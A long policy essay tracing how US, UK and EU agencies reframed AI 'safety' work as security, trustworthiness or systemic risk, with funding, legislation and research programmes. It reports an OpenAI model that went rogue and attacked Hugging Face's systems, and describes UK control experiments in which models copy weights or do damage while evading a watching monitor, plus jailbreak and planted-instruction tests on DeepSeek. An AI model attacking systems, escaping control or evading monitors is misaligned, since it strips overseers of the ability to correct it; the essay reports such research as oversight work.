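The department and its emergency agency gave the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department, and asked it to study six threats, including AI (RAND, 2024). RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), an October newsletter. The first report to Congress had been due on 23 December 2023, nine days after the House letter. So while one committee was complaining about RAND's work on extreme AI risk, a law passed by the previous Congress required the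 government to produce such work, and the government had turned to RAND for it.

Part of the explanation is that congressional committees want different things. The law sends the report to two Senate committees and two House committees, but not to House Science. Congress also used the alarming words first, so an official who studies human extinction because a statute requires it can point to the statute. NIST had no such protection when it chose its recipients. AI also looked less eccentric in a list with asteroids and nuclear war.

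However, the law required numerical estimates, based on expert judgement, for events that have never happened. No benchmarks exist for such estimates, so rejecting research on existential risk for lacking benchmarks would also mean rejecting much of the assessment that Congress ordered.

### How speculative the risks look at the end of 2026

The claims criticized as speculative have fared differently from one another since 2023. One is that AI will enable people to do severe damage, or become able to do it itself. Another is that AI systems might do damage nobody asked for. The most extreme is that such damage could be catastrophic.

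Evidence for the first claim is now strong, at least for hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not determine how much the model helped in finding them. The Commerce Department later used export controls to restrict access to two further Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a time. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, attributed the restriction to their hacking ability, according to his office. The department was by then acting against one of the "demonstrable risks" it had told its AI institute to concentrate on in 2025.

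In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte raised the case at a hearing that week. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) quotes him describing the "loss of control at OpenAI" as proof of how urgent the institute's mission was. People noticed and stopped the attack, so it was far from a permanent loss of control. But Obernolte had signed the 2023 letter complaining about unproven claims, and he was now using the vocabulary of the people he had complained about because he had an actual event to describe with it.

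The best outside assessment of the most extreme claim comes from METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. If so, this protection will weaken as models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

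METR's review also supports what the House committee wrote about secrecy. METR saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of METR's more worrying conclusions. The lawmakers were right about secrecy in 2023, and it remains a problem, but it can hide evidence of danger as well as a lack of evidence.

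### From "safety" to "demonstrable risks"

The political objection to the institute had changed before the institute was renamed. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans and referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". He also pointed to a $16 million grant from Open Philanthropy and asked for documents about RAND's role in the executive order.

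The House committee had wanted AI safety researchers to produce better evidence. Cruz objected to the purpose of their work, which he took to be control over speech, so better methods could not have answered him. Biden's officials had made it easy to confuse AI safety research with control over speech by using "safety" for risks ranging from misinformation to extinction. Cruz quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had discussed misinformation and existential threats in the same speech.

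President Trump's order of January 2025 called for AI free of "ideological bias". In March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the companies, universities and nonprofits in the institute's consortium. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* (2025) reports that NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. When NIST first invited members in 2023, it listed "responsible AI" among the expertise it wanted.

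Consortium members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and data with a partner but not pay it. The new wording therefore cancelled no grants, but it changed what hundreds of organisations could describe as their joint work with the government. The administration objected to bias research, and work on catastrophic risk lost the "safety" label because the two had shared it.

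The institute looked likely to close. Its director had left, and NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, according to Biometric Update. Fortune (2025) noted that closing the institute would not fit the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing. In June 2025, after the UK government had renamed its own institute, Lutnick kept the American one and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

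The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) repeats Cruz's theme. In it, Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The department made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

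There is a good argument for the word "demonstrable". A small institute can't test for everything, and requiring that a risk be demonstrable protects it from fashionable fears of any political colour. The House committee had also asked for roughly this. But the rule works badly for harms that might happen only once. Researchers would need to develop a test for a system that hides its aims before such a system had caused a disaster, when the risk was hardest to demonstrate. How much the rule hinders this work depends largely on whether officials accept an experiment as a demonstration or wait for an incident.

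Lutnick's list includes hidden bad behaviour in only one item, under which CAISI is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" that may arise from the use of adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. To find one, a tester must work out whether a model acts differently under conditions the tester has not seen, which is close to the question in the invented project from the first section. A method that worked on a Chinese model would be worth trying on an American one, although Lutnick doesn't ask CAISI to do so in the statement.

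The consortium kept its old name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. NIST announced that the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology, but told prospective members that much of the previous work would continue. Outsiders can't easily check this, because NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026).

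NIST's six new task groups include a restarted group on chemical and biological security. Others will work on evaluation methods, documentation, draft standards and a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The last, which has "Bias Effects" in its name, will look for solutions to misinformation and other faults of language models. NIST is running it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that intelligence analysts can use these models with confidence. A year after the White House sent NSF its list of misinformation grants to end, NIST could announce research on misinformation without apparent difficulty because the research was meant for intelligence analysts.

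### What the institute tested before and after

The institute's published tests changed less than its name did. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past Claude's safeguards, but none of these tests was for misalignment.

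Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on misalignment and for taking the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, ran much of the testing. When the Commerce Department appointed him in April 2024, seven months before the election, it described the job as testing models for capabilities of national security concern. So the institute was already defending its work as national security under Biden.

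The institute had also set up a taskforce for that work in November 2024, called TRAINS, to test AI's risks to national security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce brought together the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health to study nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. CAISI kept the taskforce under the same name, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

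CAISI's best-known test since the renaming is its September 2025 evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it compared with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

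CAISI also continued to test American products, with their makers' cooperation. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them. CAISI has signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data that stays with its owner (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). If their joint research succeeds, outsiders could test a company's model without the company revealing confidential information, which would help with the secrecy that the House committee and METR both encountered.

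| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biology, chemistry | Tested; taskforce with other agencies | Tested; larger taskforce |
| Weaknesses that attackers exploit | Tested | Tested, and more prominent |
| Foreign AI models | Little published work | A main subject |
| Bias and discrimination | Encouraged among partners | Dropped from partners' objectives; some work for intelligence analysts |
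| Misalignment | No published test of it | No published test of it |

The clearest loss is in research on bias. For catastrophic misuse, such as an AI that helps someone make a weapon, the evidence fits relabelling, since the tests and the taskforce continued. The new attention to foreign models is mild drift, because a security test of DeepSeek can use much the same methods as a test of any other model. The published tests had never covered misalignment, so they did not drop it. Public evidence can't show what the institute would have tested by now under its old name, or what CAISI does in classified work.

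### The money and H.R. 9363

Congress funded the institute despite the House letter of 2023. In January 2024 four senators, two from each party, asked for $10 million to hire staff, build testing environments and pay for joint research (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024)). Congress agreed that NIST could use "up to" that sum, which set a ceiling but added no new money to NIST's budget. That budget fell by more than 10 percent that year and stayed at the lower level in 2025, as Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in a joint letter. The institute had the same $10 million in fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, despite a new president and a new name.

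In 2026 the renamed institute received $10 million of the $55 million for AI at NIST, whose total budget was $1.85 billion. These figures come from a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and about 25 other organisations sent to House appropriators in April, asking for more. They justified the request by appealing to "responsible innovation", America's "edge" and the administration's own priorities. Their argument did not use the word "safety" or mention extinction, although one signer was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that had published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about the risk of extinction.

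Obernolte and Foushee introduced their bill, H.R. 9363, in June 2026. Its 2024 predecessor, which the committee also approved, would have set up a centre to evaluate "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the 2024 bill. So did the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, and Humane Intelligence, whose co-founder Rumman Chowdhury had welcomed the House letter as a sign that Congress was learning "how much measurement matters". The official title of the new bill, in U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is almost the same, but the sponsors dropped the phrase about robustness, resilience and safety, leaving only the evaluation "of artificial intelligence systems".

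The full text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the table of contents still uses the present name. The centre's duties would mostly concern attackers and misuse. It would work on defences against seven kinds of attack, from jailbreaks to model theft, and offer companies voluntary tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would have no power to regulate.

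The bill does not mention safety, misalignment or loss of control, but several of its duties are broad enough to include them. The centre would measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems", assess any "flaw" that results from them, and support standards for reliability and interpretability. At the committee's meeting on 25 June, members added similar duties by voice vote. The House Science Committee's summary lists an amendment from Foushee on explainability and interpretability research, one on standards for AI agents, and one from George Whitesides, a Democrat, that tells the centre to assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development". Nobody objected to listing this alongside trends in foreign competition, although AI that improves AI without human direction is central to many arguments about losing control.

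Under this bill, a director could therefore do a good deal of work on misalignment or none, depending on how much they cared about it. Congress would learn little about that choice from the annual report, since the report must cover the budget, goals, staffing, the state of international competition and new capabilities that affect national security.

The bill would also reduce what the public can learn. Any information a company gives the centre for its work would be exempt from disclosure under the records law. The centre could publish it only with the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate that company's related activity. These terms are probably needed to secure voluntary cooperation, because a company that feared publicity or regulation would have little reason to take part. But Obernolte and Foushee had complained in 2023 about groups that hide behind secrecy.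 Under their bill, the government's own evaluator would hold much of the best evidence on AI risk, and its director would decide whether to publish an assessment.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, supported a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on specially paid technical experts. In July Kratsios, the science adviser, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because the people it needs can earn far more in the private sector. A separate House draft from June, the Great American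 Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the centre $300 million over three years and have it license private auditors of AI companies (Cybersecurity Dive). Congress would still have to appropriate the money in each case.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. That vote was still the latest recorded action in August, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it must be reintroduced.

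The new Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority, may return to the word "safety". An industry coalition, the Chamber of Progress, is already asking them for AI safety standards (Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Members of both parties had begun to address extreme risks in their bills after the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu and a Republican colleague proposed an emergency "kill switch" that the government could use if an AI concealed its capabilities, evaded shutdown orders or escaped control (Office of Rep. Lieu). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and one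 of the four senators who had asked for the institute's first $10 million, proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). CAISI's mandate still rests on Lutnick's statement of June 2025, which a commerce secretary could replace without asking Congress.

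## The UK institute's change from "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its AI safety institute in February 2025, four months before the US Commerce Department renamed its own. The government had founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models and advise ministers on their risks. Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. He formally explained the change to Parliament ten days later, in a written statement and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee.

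### What Kyle told Parliament

In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that Britain could not enjoy the economic benefits of AI unless the government dealt with the risks, and that national security and protection from crime guided its approach. He said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) also said the name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no evidence of what the public expected.

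Ministers presented the change as continuity, which was only partly true. In the government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Yet the government also announced there that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle repeated "will not focus" in his letter to Onwurah, but in the written statement he used "doesn't centre", which presented the decision as a description of what the institute already did. That description is doubtful. Most of the staff may have worked on weapons and hacking all along, but Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute, had asked it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation"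 to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The government's press release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all harms that people could use AI to cause. In his statement to Parliament and in the letter, Kyle added a warning that the press release had left out. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might also come "from the models themselves", which covers misalignment without using the word. An official who wanted to study misalignment under a security label could now quote a minister. This protects such research in a similar way to the 2022 American law that ordered an assessment of extinction risk, but less strongly.

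### The critics and the reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the loss of bias research. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, pointed to scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He and Kyle both appealed to public opinion but drew opposite conclusions.

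Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She argued that advanced models are themselves a security risk in defence work, because attackers can exploit their flaws and extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve such systems too early, and wanted evaluators to be independent of companies. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what AI can do, not to put it into weapons. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger, because no law obliges companies to share their models with the UK institute, so it depends on their cooperation.

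Some observers thought that work on loss of control had gone too. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok". He saw the change as part of a British effort to fall in line with President Trump. Both governments had refused that same week to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and American Republicans such as Ted Cruz complained about censorship. The timing fits this reading, but Kyle never gave Washington as a reason.

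Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle told Onwurah that his department would continue work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports tools against discrimination, and through AI assurance, meaning checks that AI products are safe to use. The department would therefore deal with bias in products, but these programmes don't replace a public body with early access to the most advanced models, so Birtwistle's objection still has some force. The institute's later grants show that Meyer's worry about loss of control turned out to be wrong.

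### The grants before and after the new name

The institute's first grant programme began while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 the Conservative government offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" and put Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in charge, DIGIT reported. Despite Avin's background, the programme was mostly about risks to society. In its call, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the institute asked for work on "broader societal risks" beyond the capabilities of individual models. Its examples, which My Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists, included AI-generated misinformation, cyber attacks on energy or health services, and the side effects of AI systems that act on their own on digital platforms. Labour opened the first phase in October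 2024 with £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, and capped each grant at £200,000.

The institute had its new name by the time it announced the winners. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 groups applied, outside reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. Seven of the 20 projects appear from their titles and short descriptions to deal with misinformation, privacy or workers, and none of the 20 titles mentions bias. The seven include a project at the Alan Turing Institute on disinformation during security incidents and the risk of public disorder, and one at Queen Mary University of London on AI risks in the workplace.

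The government still paid for research on union members and smart glasses just after renaming the institute to emphasise national security. But the researchers had applied before the change, and cancelling a finished competition would have caused a scandal. The Challenge Fund of March 2025, the first fund that the institute opened as a security body, is therefore better evidence of its priorities. It also offered up to £200,000 per grant. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists its four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Social research, which had previously had its own programme, was now one part of a programme mostly about the models.

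The institute then created the Alignment Project, a fund entirely for research on misalignment. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, five times the earlier limit. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Canada contributed C$1 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025), and Amazon offered computing credits worth up to £5 million, according to the research funder CIFAR. The term "alignment" was also politically acceptable in Washington by then. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

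The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million, nearly seven times the total for the first phase of the systemic grants. This averages about £450,000 per project if the projects received all of it.

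The four questions from the first section can be put to both programmes.

| Question | Systemic AI Safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does it name? | Misinformation, attacks on infrastructure, side effects of AI that acts on its own | AI that people cannot fully understand or control |
| Which systems does it study? | AI already in use in hospitals, courts, workplaces and networks | Future systems more powerful than today's |
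| Would its result hold if the AI were itself the danger? | Possibly, for 5 of the 20 awards | The call aims at this, but the awards vary |
| What counts as success? | Practical measures that regulators, employers and users can adopt | Methods that keep AI systems acting as people intend and under human control |

The five systemic awards marked "possibly" fund research on how AI agents behave or how an AI should make hard choices. Two of them, at Edinburgh and King's College London, fund studies of AI agents that compete or cooperate with one another, which could show how agents come to collude without being designed to.

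The institute has described three Alignment Project awards in detail, presumably choosing attractive ones. The first went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce its incentive to deceive. The project is a direct attempt to address the risk that an AI system might hide its aims.

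The second award went to economists at Yale and MIT, who treat an AI system as a party that responds to rules and incentives, and ask what designers should let it remember. Their approach could work on a system with bad aims, because economists routinely design rules for people whose motives they can't see. The third award, at Stanford, funds a training method that leads to more predictable results. The team hopes to steer models towards aligned solutions, but it will also test whether the method trains models faster and improves performance. The objection in *Safetywashing*, that safety money can pay for progress companies would make anyway, applies here too.

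In its description of the fund, the AI Security Institute warns of "profound implications for global safety and security" and does not mention extinction or mass deaths. The UK government's announcement of the new partners, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, defends the fund in the same terms, calling alignment "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems".

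The change from "safety" to "security" left room for research on misalignment, but it probably didn't cause that research to grow. The institute was already studying AI that acts autonomously before February 2025, models were improving quickly, and outside partners contributed money. The change also didn't exclude all social harms. Ministers explicitly excluded bias, but the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still has a chapter on societal impacts. Social research's share of the grants did shrink.

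The partners may also have influenced that share. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* had questioned the fund's independence at its launch. Alignment research helps companies sell systems that do what customers want, while research on bias or lost jobs gives people grounds to complain about those systems. Alignment is therefore likely to be easier to fund when some of the money comes from companies, whether ministers use the label "safety" or "security".

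### Criminal misuse or loss of control

The criminal misuse team was the most visible change in February 2025, but criminal misuse is only one of six risk areas in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which set out the institute's priorities that May. The others are hacking, dangerous science, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, meaning the use of AI to manipulate people.

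In the crime tests the agenda describes, the institute and its government partners write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors, and reword them to make a larger set. They give these to several models, and another language model grades each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The tests so far use only text and single questions, and they measure whether a model complies, not whether its help would make a criminal more successful.

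The autonomous systems team asks whether models could escape human control. It first breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones it can test separately. The team built 50 tasks to test the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model must do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, without a second model noticing. The team also wants to know how inclined models are to cause "direct catastrophic harm" or to try to escape human control permanently. This language is much bolder than the Alignment Project's call. The American documents of 2023 showed the same pattern, with a stronger warning in the government's research plan than in NSF's solicitation.

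Other teams work on remedies. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which the institute published soon after the rename, divides this work by source of danger. One team studies safeguards against misuse, and two study loss of control. The control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators and looks for measures that would still work. In a typical experiment, some researchers build a defence, such as a second AI that watches the first and passes suspicious actions to a human auditor. Others test it with a stand-in model that tries to do damage unnoticed, in a setting that resembles a real AI laboratory. They then measure how often the defence fails. The invented project from the first section would fit easily into this work.

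The institute acknowledges that this approach is limited because, beyond some level of capability, human auditors can no longer judge what the model did. It therefore funds alignment research too.

Loss of control clearly got priority in grants. The £27 million fund is devoted to it, as are two of the Challenge Fund's four areas. In-house work is harder to compare because the crime team works with the Home Office and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims.

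The "security" label does seem to have favoured work on attackers over work on misaligned systems, but more in the Treasury's spending than in the institute's. Before the Budget of October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for cyber defence, and an extra £120 million for all of the institute's subjects. The two defence programmes deal mostly with dangers from hostile people and disease.

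MPs also noticed gaps left by the narrower remit. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. A broader remit might not have helped, since the institute can't block a model's release.

### Burnham's promise of human control

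Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026 and moved the institute into his office. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder whose councils had run the review of the systemic grants, went to a new business department, Computer Weekly reported. The OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face that month. In September, Onwurah asked what the government had concluded from the attack and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament was now pressing ministers to do more about loss of control.

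Ministers' language had changed by the autumn. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), called for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham also promised to seek an international agreement on "AI safety", a term his party had removed from the institute's name.

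Burnham relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main passages. The directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. An institute gains money and influence when a prime minister worries about its subject, but the directors stated their uncertainty, and METR's review of Anthropic had raised similar doubts in October.

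Research money followed only in part. The institute's extra £120 million came a month before Burnham's evidence, so his warning can't have caused it. The summer's incidents probably helped. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put pressure on governments. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and named no new fund for outside research on alignment.

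The Alignment Project had stopped taking applications. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it promised that the next round would open "this summer". By August 2026, it was saying in a notice on *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to offer other academic grants but did not give their subject or size. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the government was supporting the institute's work on alignment "in particular".

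This does not necessarily mean that ministers had lost interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, advise the institute not to become a research funder because running a fund takes time from the specialists who test models. The institute's testing was also under threat. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and British access returned only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute help set research priorities with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for example on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. ARIA would presumably pay for the projects, and Parliament has exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public see how other agencies choose projects.

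## The European Union from "trustworthy AI" to "systemic risk"

Britain openly funds research on loss of control, although no British law requires it to. The European Union took up the subject later, through legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs the research budget. It must justify its spending to the European Parliament, the member governments and a court of auditors. Since 2018 the Commission has preferred the label "trustworthy AI", a term US House members later praised NIST for using.

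A group of 52 outside experts defined "trustworthy AI". The Commission appointed them in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then to advise on policy and investment. The group had 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, according to a slide that one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, showed at the European Parliament. Metzinger (2019) added that only four were philosophers. The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) mentions a proposal to invest at least €7 billion in AI through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and Digital Europe, which helps to put digital technology into use.

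### What the experts cut

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. Under the draft, trustworthy AI had to respect rights and ethical principles and be technically robust. The first chapter closed with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". According to a note above the last one, the members had found it "highly controversial" and had not reached agreement.

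The experts conceded that these concerns were speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but argued that the harm could be very great. They gave three examples: AI with subjective experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote they explained that a self-improving system might lose "alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because its goals might not survive the process. The footnote describes misalignment more directly than NSF's 2023 solicitation does. The experts also wanted society to "invest resources into minimizing epistemic indeterminacy about long-term risks", meaning to pay for research on how likely and how serious these risks are.

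The group received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version still included the passage on longer-term concerns, but in a much weaker form.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | First chapter, before the requirements for trustworthy AI | A list of examples at the end |
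| The three examples | In the main text | In a footnote, which adds superintelligence and says that many members think such things unrealistic |
| Reasons for concern | Footnotes on machines that suffer, on human responsibility and on lost alignment | Cut |
| Status of the concerns | Experts can "identify" them | Experts can "hypothesize" them |
| What to do | Invest resources in reducing the uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |

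For research funding, the change in recommended action mattered most. The Commission could ignore the guidelines, but an official who wanted to fund work on misalignment in 2019 could have quoted the draft to justify it. The final text contained only a suggestion to monitor the issue.

### Who wanted the cuts

Metzinger responded immediately with an op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts. He called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He complained that they ignored long-term risks, and dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He thought the label was used to make an investment strategy look better. Olle Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with text that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

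The evidence suggests that the pressure to remove the extreme, long-term risks came from academics rather than industry. *No red lines*, for which Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members, describes two separate disputes. One was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to list. Industry members pushed to remove the term, and Ursula Pachl, who represented a consumer organisation, named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as the main opponent. The other dispute was over long-term risks. Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to withdraw unless that passage was removed. Klöver and Fanta wrongly report that the section disappeared completely, although they quote the footnote that survived.

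*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator at the Commission, confirms much of this. The members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and their positions often didn't depend on whether they came from a company, a university or a charity. Most agreed that somebody should assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether those risks included general intelligence and artificial moral agents. Smuha had an interest in defending the process, but her account of the division matches the one the group's critics gave journalists.

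The group's rules also help explain the result. It aimed for consensus and would vote only if that failed, so a few determined members could block a passage that most would have accepted. Any member could have published a dissent, but none did, including Metzinger. The wording could become milder without any legislator objecting. The draft's examples probably hurt it too, because a question about control appeared next to one about whether machines might suffer, and a member who found the second absurd had a reason to reject both.

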